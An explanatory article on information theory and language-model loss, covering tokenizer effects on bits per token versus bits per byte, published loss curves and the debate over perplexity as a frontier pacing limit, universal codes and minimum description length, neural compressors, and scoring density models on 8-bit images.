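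Only bits per byte has a denominator that the model's designer can't change. A *tokenizer* is the program that cuts text into tokens, and different tokenizers cut the same text differently. Playcode's *The Same TypeScript Costs 73% More Tokens on Claude Than GPT* measured a 2,888-character file of TypeScript, a programming language. OpenAI's o200k tokenizer cut it into 681 tokens, and the newest tokenizer for Anthropic's Claude models cut it into 1,178. If two models, one with each tokenizer, both encoded this file in 900 bits, the first would score 1.32 bits per token and the second 0.76. Both would score 0.31 bits per byte, assuming each character takes one byte.

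| Tokenizer | Tokens | Bits per token | Nats per token | Perplexity | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o200k | 681 | 1.32 | 0.916 | 2.50 | 0.312 |
| Claude's newest | 1,178 | 0.76 | 0.530 | 1.70 | 0.312 |

The compressed files are equally long, but the second model's loss per token is 42% lower because it makes more predictions, each covering less text. In practice, a new tokenizer also changes what the model learns, so the total code length may change too. The per-token loss alone isn't enough to separate this change from the effect of splitting the text into more tokens.

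Several token sequences can usually represent the same text, but the standard calculation counts only the probability of the one that the tokenizer produces. The text's total probability under the model is at least as high as that sequence's, so its ideal code length may be slightly shorter than the reported one.

### OpenAI's loss record

OpenAI published its own figures of this kind in November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, treats a compressor and a predictor as equivalent and proposes perplexity as a metric that AI developers could share. The equivalence holds in both directions, because arithmetic coding turns a predictor into a compressor, and the budget argument in the previous section turns the codeword lengths of any uniquely decodable code into probabilities. Pachocki's proposal goes beyond this equivalence by treating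 better compression as a sign of more capable AI.

The record covers 13 models, beginning with GPT-3.5, all tested on the same code from OpenAI's own software. The developers held this code out of training. The figures are for *base models*, which have only been through pretraining, when a model learns to predict a large body of text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the log-perplexity on OpenAI's chart as the average negative natural logarithm of the next token's probability, so the unit is nats per token.

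GPT-4o's figure is about 0.904 nats per token, which equals 1.30 bits per token or a perplexity of 2.47. If tokens in OpenAI's code average just over four characters, as they do in Playcode's file, the code length is about 0.31 bits per byte, compared with 8 bits per byte uncompressed.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the loss record. From 2022 to early 2026, the loss fell by about 0.022 nats per token each year. After February 2026, it fell at a rate of about 0.156 nats per token a year, 7.1 times as fast. At the faster rate, the ideal encoding of a million tokens of code, initially about 160 kilobytes, shrinks by about 28 kilobytes a year. The later line covers less than a year, so its slope is much less certain than the earlier one's.

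The tokenizer may have produced the break. O'Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, objects that two equally capable models can have different losses because their tokenizers and vocabularies differ. This is a serious worry because the effect can be large. In the TypeScript example, the tokenizer alone changed the loss by 0.386 nats per token, equivalent to more than 17 years of progress at the slower rate.

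*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, raises the concern that OpenAI's chart may not correct for the switch from the cl100k tokenizer to o200k with GPT-4o. The o200k vocabulary is about twice as large, and larger vocabularies tend to produce fewer, longer tokens, which raises the loss per token. An uncorrected chart would therefore probably understate the progress from GPT-4 to GPT-4o. But the blog dates the faster fall in loss to GPT-5.3, and Playcode lists the GPT-5 models under o200k, so the earlier switch does not explain it.

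According to the same blog, the philosopher Toby Ord suspects some kind of measurement artefact. The blog's author doubts this but notes that OpenAI acknowledges using only a small held-out sample. A small sample is less of a problem for comparing models than for measuring one, because all the models are tested on the same easy and hard passages. The sample can still misrepresent code in general.

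### What a lower loss shows about prediction

The loss on this sample estimates a cross-entropy, which is the average ideal code length under a model Q when the data come from a distribution P. Here P is the distribution of OpenAI's own source code. A lower loss shows that Q predicts that source code better, but not necessarily French novels or medical records. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) built Paloma, a benchmark that measures fit separately in 546 domains of English and source code, to avoid assuming that perplexity on one distribution carries over to others.

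Training data also complicate the comparison. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on different combinations of model designs and text collections from 2019 to 2025. They ranked the results by question-answering benchmarks rather than by loss on a fixed dataset, because loss would favor a text collection that happens to resemble the test data. Better data multiplied training efficiency by 12.0, and better model designs multiplied it by 3.7. So if OpenAI's recent models were trained on more code, some of the fall in loss could come from a closer match with the test data.

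Evidence from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, makes this explanation less likely. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tested base models on web text, code and a miscellaneous mix, all from after the models' training data ended. The results on the three mixes correlated strongly. OpenAI's models could be different, but models with a low loss on code usually have a low loss on other text too.

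The size of an improvement is also hard to interpret, because nobody knows the entropy of OpenAI's code. On average, the loss can't fall below that entropy, so a better model can reduce only the excess above it. GPT-4.5's loss of 0.876 is 0.028 below GPT-4o's. That improvement would be about 14% of GPT-4o's excess if the entropy were 0.7 nats per token, but less than 5% if it were 0.3.

### Capability without a shorter code

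Pachocki suggested that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they understood and could monitor AI behaviour well enough. In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan replied with Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan welcomed the data but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary, lists them: loss doesn't reflect gains from reinforcement learning, developers can change the number through their choice of training set-up and test format, and a cap could lead them to use more reinforcement learning, which may be riskier.

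Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining and rewards a model for results, such as solving a problem. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures that Kaplan used. The scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

| Model | Base model's loss, nats per token | Bits per token | Capability score |
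|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 1.304 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 1.304 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 1.301 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 1.264 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 were built from models that compress almost equally well, but o3 scores 22 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has the shortest code of the four but still scores 12 points below o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly equal losses, but score 130, 133 and 140.

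None of this conflicts with Shannon's theorem. The loss is for the base model, while the score is for a product that has had further training and may write out long chains of reasoning before it answers. That product has a different distribution over text, and its developers did not train it to encode OpenAI's software in fewer bits.

Kaplan also warned against comparing the heights of the two companies' curves, since each company measures loss on its own data, and oaoage reports that only the slopes are comparable. If both curves show loss per token, the slopes also depend on the tokenizers. A tokenizer that produces 1.73 times as many tokens for the same text makes the same yearly saving in bits per byte look 1.73 times smaller. Reporting percentage changes avoids this problem, and so does publishing the total bits and bytes.

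Ivanov estimated how much capability grows at a fixed loss, using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and adjusting their losses for differences in tokenizers. A linear formula with only the base model's loss and the release date as inputs accounted for 90% of the variation in scores on the Epoch index. At equal loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% of the 13.3 points a year gained by the best open-weight models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). Compression was therefore informative about capability, but scores would have risen about half as fast even if compression had not improved. Ivanov was unsure whether this applies to the leading closed models.

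Developers could also deliberately worsen a model's measured perplexity. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that never outputs the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity on that text is infinite. Subtler changes would be harder to detect. If a developer added 40 bits to the code length of a token that occurs once in a thousand tokens, the average would rise by 0.04 bits per token, which equals the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5.

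A low loss is much harder to fake than a high one, because a model that has not seen the test data can encode them in few bits only by predicting them well. This supports Kaplan's view that loss gives a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper bound.

### Is the relation a straight line?

Researchers made a stronger claim in 2024, that average benchmark scores rise almost linearly across language models as bits per character fall. In 2025, researchers who tested code models found a logarithmic curve instead, and suggested that the earlier line was a short part of that curve. A line and a logarithmic curve are hard to tell apart over a narrow range of models. Ivanov's good linear fit doesn't settle which is right, because it depended on the models' release dates as well as their loss.

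If capability followed loss along one fixed line, a sevenfold acceleration in loss should have produced a sharp bend in capability scores. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, says that two capability measures, the Epoch index and one called MCI, show no such bend. METR's researchers suggest that models differ in how well they use several output tokens. Perplexity tests one token at a time, given the correct preceding text, whereas a model working on a task has to build on its own earlier output. METR offers this only as a hypothesis, in a note that it reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports.

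## Coding when the true distribution is unknown

A model's loss can be high because the data are hard to predict or because the model predicts them badly. Shannon's theorem assumes that the encoder uses the true probabilities P. If it uses a model Q instead, the average code gets longer, and a short calculation gives the exact difference.

### The price of the wrong model

Multiplying and dividing by P(x) inside the logarithm splits the cross-entropy, the average ideal code length under Q, in two:

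Σ P(x) log₂(1/Q(x)) = Σ P(x) log₂(1/P(x)) + Σ P(x) log₂(P(x)/Q(x)) = H(P) + D(P‖Q).

The Kullback–Leibler divergence D(P‖Q) is never negative, as the proof of the lower bound showed, and it is zero only if Q equals P. The entropy doesn't depend on Q, so the only way to shorten the code is to reduce the divergence. Williams (2023), in *Structured Generative Models for Scene Understanding*, gives this as a reason to fit models by minimising the divergence.

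For the four-symbol source and the model with the reversed probabilities, the calculation looks like this:

| Symbol | P | Q | Bits under P | Bits under Q | P × extra bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1/2 | 1/8 | 1 | 3 | +1.000 |
| b | 1/4 | 1/8 | 2 | 3 | +0.250 |
| c | 1/8 | 1/4 | 3 | 2 | −0.125 |
| d | 1/8 | 1/2 | 3 | 1 | −0.250 |

The last column adds up to 0.875 bits. Adding the entropy of 1.75 bits gives the 2.625 bits found earlier. The wrong model has shorter codewords for c and d, but those symbols are too rare to make up for the longer codeword for a.

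A model can do far worse than this. Suppose someone estimates the probabilities from ten symbols and d happens not to be among them, which has about a 26% chance of happening. The estimate might be 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 0. As long as no d turns up, this model gives shorter codes than the true distribution, because c takes 2 bits instead of 3. But d has probability zero and so no codeword, which makes the cross-entropy infinite.

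If we swap the two distributions, so that the data come from the model without d and the encoder uses the code for the original source, the excess is only 0.25 bits per symbol. The order of the arguments in D(P‖Q) therefore matters, and the distribution that produces the data comes first.

The usual fix is to give every symbol a small nonzero probability. Mixing the faulty model with 1% of a uniform distribution gives d a probability of 0.0025, or a code length of 8.64 bits, and lengthens the code for any other symbol by less than 0.015 bits. The average code length is then 2.33 bits, which is still inefficient for this source, but the code can encode every message.

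### Why a loss doesn't reveal the entropy

A measured loss estimates the sum H(P) + D(P‖Q), but not the two terms separately. Apart from sampling error, it is an upper bound on the entropy, but it can't be used on its own to determine how much a better model would reduce the loss. For example, a loss of 2.625 bits per symbol could come from the reversed model, where a third of the loss is avoidable, or from a perfect model of a source with a larger alphabet, where none of it is.

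The bound can be extremely loose. A stream cipher can turn a secret random key of 256 bits into a sequence of a billion bits that looks like fair coin flips. The sequence has an entropy of at most 256 bits, since the key determines all of it, but without the key the best loss achievable in practice is about one bit for each bit of the sequence. Repeated failure to lower a loss is therefore some evidence that the remaining loss is entropy, but attempts to predict a cipher's output would fail in the same way.

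The bound also applies only to data that the designer did not use to fit the model. If a fair coin lands heads 55 times in 100 flips, a model fitted to those flips encodes them in 99.3 bits, although the entropy is 100 bits.

Comparisons between models are more reliable. Both losses contain the same H(P), so subtracting one from the other leaves only the difference between the divergences. The fixed-length code for the four-symbol source averages 2 bits, so even without knowing P, we can tell that at least 0.625 of the reversed model's 2.625 bits are avoidable.

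### What a small excess leaves open

The divergence weights each term by P(x), so a model can badly underestimate the probability of a rare outcome with little effect on the average code length. If an outcome has probability one in a million under P, and Q makes it a million times less probable, its code is about 20 bits too long. This adds only 0.00002 bits to the average.

Errors in the other direction can add just as little to the average code length. Suppose the alphabet has a fifth symbol, e, that the source never produces. If a model gives e a probability of 1/2 and halves the probabilities of the other four, their ideal codes each become exactly one bit longer. The ideal code for e is one bit long, which is shorter than the code for any of the other four.

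When each symbol is a whole image, a few extra bits per symbol make little difference to the code length. Suppose a model Q produces an image from P with probability 2^(−100) and an image from some unrelated distribution the rest of the time. Almost none of its samples resemble the data. But Q(x) is at least 2^(−100) × P(x) for every image x, so coding with Q instead of P takes at most 100 extra bits per image. For a small colour picture with 3,072 pixel values, that is about 0.03 bits per value.

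A model can therefore have an excellent average code length on data from P and still assign almost any code lengths to data from other distributions. A later section applies the identity to such data.

### Coding with an unknown coin

Reserving some probability for every outcome is a crude way to prepare for an unknown P. A more systematic approach is to choose a family of distributions and look for a *universal code*, which compresses any data nearly as well as a code built from the best distribution in the family for that data.

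The family here is all possible coins, and the data are 100 independent flips with 90 heads. The best-fitting coin lands heads 90% of the time and encodes the flips in 46.9 bits, but only someone who knew beforehand which coin to use could achieve that length. Peter Grünwald's *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* shows that no code can match the best coin for every string of flips. The argument, like the proof of Shannon's bound, uses the fact that the probabilities a code assigns to all strings can sum to at most 1. To match the best coin every time, a code would have to give each string at least the probability it has under its own best coin. That probability is 1 for 100 heads and 1 for 100 tails, so these two strings alone bring the sum to 2. Over all strings of 100 flips, the sum is about 13.2.

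**Two-part codes.** The sender can first describe a coin and then encode the flips with it. There are 101 possible numbers of heads, so naming the best coin takes log₂ 101 = 6.66 bits, and the total is 53.56 bits. This is wasteful in two ways. The second part reserves codewords for strings with other numbers of heads, even though the receiver already knows there are 90. The description of the coin is also needlessly precise, since it is hard to distinguish a coin with probability 0.90 from one with 0.91 from 100 flips. With only nine coins to choose from (0.1, 0.2, ..., 0.9), naming one takes 3.17 bits and the total falls to 50.07 bits.

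**Mixtures.** The sender and receiver can instead average the distributions in the family, using weights agreed beforehand, and use the code for the average. Statisticians call the average a Bayesian mixture and the weights a *prior*. If coin θ has weight W(θ), the mixture gives x a probability of at least W(θ) × P(x | θ), so its code for x is at most log₂(1/W(θ)) bits longer than the code for θ. This bound holds for every coin, including the one that gives x the highest probability. A two-part code with the same weights uses only the largest term of the sum, so it is never shorter than the mixture code. For the 101 coins with equal weights, the mixture code needs 50.65 bits and the two-part code needs 53.56.

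**Codes that learn as they go.** The coder can also predict each flip from the flips before it. Predicting with the plain frequency fails quickly: after two tails it gives heads a probability of zero, and the next head can't be encoded. Laplace's rule avoids this by pretending to have seen one extra head and one extra tail. After h heads in m flips, the probability of heads is

(h + 1) / (m + 2).

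If a sequence begins heads, heads, tails, the predictions for what actually happened are 1/2, 2/3 and 1/4, which cost 1, 0.58 and 2 bits. The receiver keeps the same counts, so the sender never has to transmit anything about the coin. When all 100 probabilities are multiplied, the order of the flips drops out, and for 90 heads the result is

1 / (101 × C(100, 10)),

where C(100, 10), about 17.3 trillion, is the number of ways to place the ten tails. The code length is 6.66 + 43.98 = 50.63 bits, against 46.90 for the best-fitting coin. Those are the same two terms as in a code that first states the number of heads and then picks out one string among those with that number. Laplace's rule is also identical to a mixture of all coins from 0 to 1 with equal weight.

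**Normalized maximum likelihood.** Y. M. Shtarkov's 1987 solution divides each of the impossible probabilities by their sum, 13.2. Every string's code is then log₂ 13.2 = 3.72 bits longer than under its own best coin. No code has a smaller worst-case excess, because any other distribution gives at least one string a lower probability, and the excess for that string is above 3.72 bits.

| Code for 100 flips | 50 heads | 90 heads | 100 heads |
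|---|---|---|---|
| Best coin in hindsight (no code achieves this for all strings) | 100.00 | 46.90 | 0.00 |
| Two-part, 101 coins | 106.66 | 53.56 | 6.66 |
| Two-part, nine coins | 103.17 | 50.07 | 18.37 |
| Laplace's rule | 103.01 | 50.63 | 6.66 |
| Same rule, adding 1/2 instead of 1 | 103.65 | 50.56 | 4.15 |
| Normalized maximum likelihood | 103.72 | 50.62 | 3.72 |

The nine-coin code is the shortest at 90 heads because its list includes 0.9, but it does badly at 100 heads because the list doesn't include 1. With 50 heads, every universal code is at least about 3 bits longer than writing down the flips. The best code depends on the string, but all of them stay close to the hindsight figure, except the nine-coin code at the extremes.

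### What each parameter costs

Most of the entries for 90 heads exceed the best coin's code length by 3 to 4 bits. In general, each adjustable parameter adds about ½ log₂ n bits for n data points, which is 3.3 bits here. This is because the frequency of heads in n flips typically differs from the true probability by about 1/√n. The data can therefore distinguish only about √n coins, and specifying one of them takes ½ log₂ n bits.

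For a family with k parameters, Grünwald and Roos (2019), in *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, give the code length as

−log₂ P(x | best-fitting parameters) + (k/2) log₂ n + C,

where C doesn't depend on n. The formula has conditions. It holds for what statisticians call regular families, such as coins, dice and bell curves, in which different parameter values give different distributions. A mixture needs a prior that is continuous and positive everywhere, and a two-part code needs a well-chosen grid. The best-fitting parameters must also stay away from the edge of their range. The column for 100 heads shows what happens otherwise: Laplace's rule exceeds the best coin by 6.66 bits there, about twice the usual amount. Finally, k has to be much smaller than n.

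Codes that estimate their parameters as the data arrive have a weaker guarantee, which holds on average for data that come from the family. *Asymptotic Log-loss of Prequential Maximum Likelihood Codes*, by Grünwald and de Rooij, shows that for one-parameter families, the multiplier of ½ log₂ n can change if the true distribution lies outside the family, so such a code can do better or worse than a mixture code.

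For normalized maximum likelihood, the constant is known as well. The excess is close to

(k/2) log₂(n/2π) + log₂ ∫ √|I(θ)| dθ,

where I(θ), the Fisher information, measures how quickly the distribution changes as the parameters move. For the coin the integral equals π, so the formula gives 3.65 bits at n = 100, near the exact 3.72. (Grünwald's tutorial prints the coin's constant with a stray −3, which would leave only 0.65 bits.)

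This constant can decide between two theories. The *minimum description length* principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, recommends the family that gives the data the shortest total code. A family flexible enough to fit anything would always be chosen on fit alone, so the total includes a term for flexibility. Cueva (2026), in *Theory as Data Compression*, tested the principle on two economic theories of how people value gambles, each with two parameters. In Expected Utility, both parameters affect the curvature of the same function, so their effects largely overlap, while the parameters in Dual Theory have separate effects. The flexibility term is 1.88 nats for Expected Utility and 5.12 nats for Dual Theory.

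Cueva simulated 10,000 datasets from each theory, with 50 gambles in each dataset. BIC, a standard criterion that uses a penalty of (k/2) log n and omits the constant, correctly identified 48% of the datasets that came from Expected Utility, while normalized maximum likelihood identified 99%. BIC gave both theories the same penalty, so it compared only their fit, and Dual Theory can often fit noisy data from Expected Utility better than Expected Utility itself can.

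### Neural networks break the formula

A neural network isn't a regular family, because many parameter settings give the same distribution. For example, swapping two of its internal units, along with their connections, leaves its predictions unchanged. If we apply (k/2) log₂ n anyway, with a trillion data points it assigns about 20 bits to each parameter, although 16 are usually enough to store one.

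Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, extended the theory to such *singular* models. They start from the volume of the region of parameter settings whose distributions lie within a small divergence ε of the true one. In a regular family with k parameters, the volume shrinks like ε^(k/2) as ε falls. In a singular family it shrinks more slowly, roughly like ε^λ, with an exponent λ, the *learning coefficient*, below k/2. A larger region is easier to point to, so it needs a shorter description. They prove that a two-part code exists whose excess over the true distribution's code is

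λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a bounded term,

where m is a whole number that describes the region's shape. In a model with two parameters of which one has no effect, λ is 1/2 instead of 1, and the formula charges for one parameter, as it should.

The theorem assumes independent data, a true distribution that the network can represent exactly, and probabilities that never fall below some positive minimum. Text satisfies none of these conditions very well, so the experiments are more informative for language models. Urdshals and colleagues took Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and rounded the parameters more and more coarsely until the loss had risen by 0.5. Over much of training, the number of rounding levels needed to stay within that limit rose linearly with the estimated learning coefficient (R² = 0.98 for the checkpoints in the fit). That supports λ as a measure of how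 compressible a network is. But nobody knows the true λ of a large language model, and the estimates are sensitive to the settings of the estimation procedure.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) points out that normalized maximum likelihood, one of the four kinds of universal code, is infeasible for deep networks because it would require refitting the network to every possible dataset. A two-part code is feasible but has to include the weights. The code that learns as it goes, also called *prequential* coding, is more attractive because the weights never have to be transmitted. Sender and receiver start from the same randomly initialized network. The sender encodes a batch of data with the current network, the receiver decodes it, and both then train on that batch in exactly the same way. Retraining after every data point would be too slow, so *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*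 (2026) computes the code length block by block.

The total code length is the area under the training loss curve, provided that each batch is new. Researchers often treat the part of this area above the final loss, the excess length, as the description length of the trained network. This is plausible because anyone with the coded data and the training program can reconstruct the network, but for years it was only a heuristic. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) proves a version of it, in which the excess length is an upper bound on a description length for the parameters. That description length is relative to the distribution over trained parameters that the training algorithm induces. It doesn't depend directly on the number of parameters, and it could differ for the same architecture trained with a different optimizer. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*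 (2026) likewise notes that the prequential length depends on the learning algorithm and includes no penalty for the model's size.

### A text model that compresses images

An experiment at Google DeepMind showed how much this accounting matters. In *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023), Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues used language models with arithmetic coding to compress three one-gigabyte datasets: Wikipedia text, small greyscale patches of photographs, and recorded speech. The largest model, Chinchilla, has 70 billion parameters and had been trained mainly on text. The researchers cut the data into chunks of 2,048 bytes and converted the image and sound bytes into text the model could process.

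| Compressor | Wikipedia | Images | Speech | Wikipedia, with the model counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3% | 70.7% | 36.4% | 32.3% |
| LZMA2 | 23.0% | 57.9% | 29.9% | 23.0% |
| PNG (made for images) | 42.9% | 58.5% | 32.2% | 42.9% |
| FLAC (made for audio) | 89.5% | 61.9% | 30.9% | 89.5% |
| Small transformer, 3.2 million parameters | 17.0% | 215.8% | 228.2% | 17.7% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 8.9% | 53.4% | 23.1% | 1,408.9% |
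| Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters | 8.3% | 48.0% | 21.0% | 14,008.3% |

The percentages are compressed size divided by original size. The abstract's figures for Chinchilla, 43.4% on images and 16.4% on speech, don't match the table of results. By either set of figures, Chinchilla, a text model, compressed images better than PNG and speech better than FLAC.

Chinchilla can compress kinds of data it was not trained on because it is, in effect, a code that learns from its context. Its weights stay fixed, but each prediction depends on the earlier bytes in the chunk, and compression improves as the chunk goes on. Training on varied text seems to have made it a flexible predictor of sequences in general.

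The small transformers trained only on Wikipedia, however, make image data about twice as long when they encode it. Increasing their size from 800,000 to 3.2 million parameters improved the rate on Wikipedia from 21.7% to 17.0%, but worsened it on images from 185.1% to 215.8% and on speech from 131.1% to 228.2%. The cross-entropy on P, the Wikipedia distribution, could not have revealed this much worse fit to foreign data.

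The audio result has not generalized well. *Benchmarking Language Modeling for Lossless Compression of Full-Fidelity Audio* (2026) repeated the method with two Llama 2 models on a wider range of recordings, including music and birdsong. FLAC compressed better than the language models in almost every case. On one 8-bit bird dataset, it shrank the files about sixfold, compared with fourfold for the language models. The clearest exception was SC09, a collection of spoken digits, so the 2023 finding may apply more to speech than to audio in general.

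The last column of the table corresponds to a two-part code. Delétang and colleagues count two bytes for each parameter, so Chinchilla adds 140 gigabytes to the code for a one-gigabyte file. At its rate on Wikipedia, it would have to compress about 950 gigabytes of similar text to overtake LZMA2. Smaller models break even sooner. In *Compression and Intelligence*, Greene (2026) used the Qwen3 models to compress a megabyte of news published a year after their release. The smallest, with 600 million parameters, needed 0.80 bits per byte, compared with 2.47 for the general-purpose compressor zstd. Including the weights raised this to 4,801 bits per byte, and Greene estimates that the model would break even at around 2.88 gigabytes of news.

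Whether to count the model's weights in the compressed size depends on the question. If the receiver already has the model, the size without the weights is how much data must be sent. It is also a fair test of prediction if the model was finished before the data existed, as with Greene's news. Chinchilla's training data included Wikipedia, so its 8.3% there may partly reflect memorised text. If the weights are not counted and the data existed before the model was finished, a program can trivially reproduce the file by containing it.

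### tufazip

Matt Mahoney's *Large Text Compression Benchmark* prevents that trick by adding the size of the zipped decompressor to the score. Its test file is the same billion bytes of Wikipedia. In October 2026, Tommy He of Tufa Labs described an entry called tufazip, which has a total of 105,388,353 bytes, or 10.5% of the original. *tufazip* (He, 2026) reports that this was the second-best result on the benchmark when he submitted it in September, and the best from any program that relies on a neural network alone for its predictions. The best earlier neural entry, nncp, needed 107,261,318 bytes.

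The network has 163 million parameters, which at two bytes each would take up 326 megabytes, three times the size of the whole entry. He avoids storing most of this by combining a two-part code with one that learns from the text during encoding. The transmitted part is a smaller network, trained beforehand and compressed to 4.33 megabytes, or about one bit per parameter. The program copies the smaller network's two trained layers into twelve, which then develop separately as the full network trains on the text it has just encoded. The decoder repeats this training as it recovers the text.

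The 4.33 megabytes make up about 4% of the total, and they are worth including only if the head start saves more than that. He could check this directly, since the score reflects both the added bytes and the savings. He chose among configurations by testing them on the first tenth of the file. This doesn't cast doubt on the result, as it would in an ordinary machine-learning experiment, because the 105,388,353 bytes already include all the information about the file that the decoder needs.

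## Converting a probability density into a code length

A language model gives each token a probability, which an arithmetic coder can use directly. Many image models give densities instead, and the negative logarithm of a density is not a code length. It can be negative. For example, a number spread evenly over a quarter of a unit has density 4, so −log₂ q(x) is −2 bits. It also depends on the units. Measuring heights in centimetres instead of metres divides every density by 100, which raises −log₂ q(x) by 6.64 bits for the same heights.

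### Rounding to bins

A density becomes a code length once the sender and receiver agree on how finely to round. Suppose they divide a d-dimensional space into cubic bins of side δ, and the sender transmits only which bin contains x. A bin has volume δ^d. If the density hardly varies inside the bin, the bin's probability is about q(x) × δ^d, so

ideal code length ≈ −log₂ q(x) − d × log₂ δ.

For the number spread over a quarter of a unit, rounding to 1/256 gives −2 + 8 = 6 bits, which is correct because the interval contains 64 equally likely bins. The code length also no longer depends on the choice of units. If heights are rounded to the nearest centimetre, δ is 0.01 in metres and 1 in centimetres, so switching from metres to centimetres subtracts 6.64 bits from −log₂ δ and adds them to −log₂ p(x).

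For a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1), the average of −log₂ q(x) is ½ log₂(2πe), or 2.05 bits. This average is the *differential entropy*. Rounding to 1/256 gives an average code length of

2.05 + 8 = 10.05 bits.

Encoding the value 0 takes 9.33 bits, while encoding 3 takes 15.82. Halving δ adds one bit per dimension, so the 2.05 bits alone are not an amount of information, but they are useful for comparing two distributions at the same precision.

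The approximation fails when the density varies a lot within a bin. Daniels, D'Ambrosia and colleagues (2026), in *The Entropy of Floating-Point Numbers*, give an exact formula for the average, which for equal bins is

H(rounded X) = h(X) − d × log₂ δ + D(f‖g).

Here h(X) is the differential entropy, f is the density of X, and g is the density obtained by averaging f within each bin. The divergence is never negative, so leaving it out can only underestimate the average code length. For the standard normal with bins of width 1/256, the divergence is about a millionth of a bit. It is much larger for a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.01, rounded to the nearest whole number. The result is practically always 0, which needs practically no bits, but the approximation gives 2.05 − 6.64, or about −4.6 bits, because it omits a divergence of about 4.6 bits.

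Computers often store real numbers in floating-point form, in which the bins get wider as the numbers get larger, so the average of log₂ δ over the data replaces the constant. Daniels and colleagues show that multiplying all the data by the same number then hardly changes the entropy. By their formula, a normally distributed number with mean 0 has about 26.5 bits of entropy in the usual 32-bit format, whatever its standard deviation, as long as few values are too large or too small for the format.

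### Scoring 8-bit images

The pixel values in an ordinary image file are whole numbers from 0 to 255, so the bins already exist and have side 1. A continuous model fitted directly to these integers gets a meaningless score. Suppose a model uses the same density for every pixel value, a mixture of 256 equally weighted bell curves, one centered on each integer, with a standard deviation of one millionth. The density at each integer is about 1,560, which gives a score of −10.6 bits per value, and narrower bell curves improve the score without limit. Yet the model captures only that pixel values are integers, and a code built from it uses 8 bits per value, the same as no compression. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, warn that such scores can be arbitrarily good even on test data. Held-out images don't expose the problem because they consist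 of integers too.

The usual remedy is *dequantization*, which means adding random noise to the integers. Let u be uniform noise between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each value. The continuous model q implies a discrete model Q, which gives an image x the total probability in its unit cube:

Q(x) = ∫ q(x + u) du.

Jensen's inequality states that the average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average. Therefore

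∫ log₂ q(x + u) du ≤ log₂ ∫ q(x + u) du = log₂ Q(x).

The left side, the average log-density of the noisy image, is a lower bound on the discrete log-likelihood, so its negative is an upper bound on the ideal code length. For example, if the density is 0.3 in one half of a bin and 0.1 in the other, the bin has probability 0.2 and an ideal code length of 2.32 bits, while the negative average log-density is 2.53 bits. The two are equal only if the density is constant within the bin.

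The bound also means the average noisy score can't exceed zero, because Q(x) is a probability and its logarithm is at most zero. *Flow++* (2019), which introduced a type of normalizing flow, gives this as the reason a model trained on noisy data can't collapse onto the integers.

To score a set of 8-bit images with a density model, a researcher can proceed as follows:

1. Add uniform noise between 0 and 1 to every pixel value.
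2. Compute −log₂ q for the noisy image, and add −log₂ δ for each value if the model uses rescaled pixels.
3. Average over the images, preferably with several draws of noise for each.
4. Divide by the number of values in an image.

The result is in *bits per dimension*. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, contains colour images of 32 × 32 pixels. Each image has 3 × 32 × 32 = 3,072 values, or dimensions, and takes up 24,576 bits uncompressed, which is 8 bits per dimension. *Implicit Variational Rejection Sampling* (2026) reports 2.51 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 for a model called CR-NVAE, and 2.43 after an improvement. That is about 7,711 and 7,465 bits per image, or 31.4% and 30.4% of the raw size. The difference of 0.08 bits per dimension means that the improved model gives a typical image about 2^246 times as much probability.

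Step 2 matters because most software rescales the pixels before training. After adding noise, dividing by 256 squeezes each value's range from 256 units to 1 and multiplies its density by 256. This raises the log-density by 8 bits per dimension, or 24,576 bits for the whole image. For a model that achieves 2.51 bits per dimension, the uncorrected scores would be:

| Range of noisy pixel values | Width of a bin | −log₂ density per value | Correction | Bits per dimension |
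|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 256 | 1 | 2.51 | 0 | 2.51 |
| −1 to 1 | 1/128 | −4.49 | +7 | 2.51 |
| 0 to 1 | 1/256 | −5.49 | +8 | 2.51 |

*StAD* (2026), a faster method for computing the likelihoods of diffusion models, includes this correction in its formula as an "offset". If a paper leaves the correction out, its results are hard to compare with others unless it states the pixel range.

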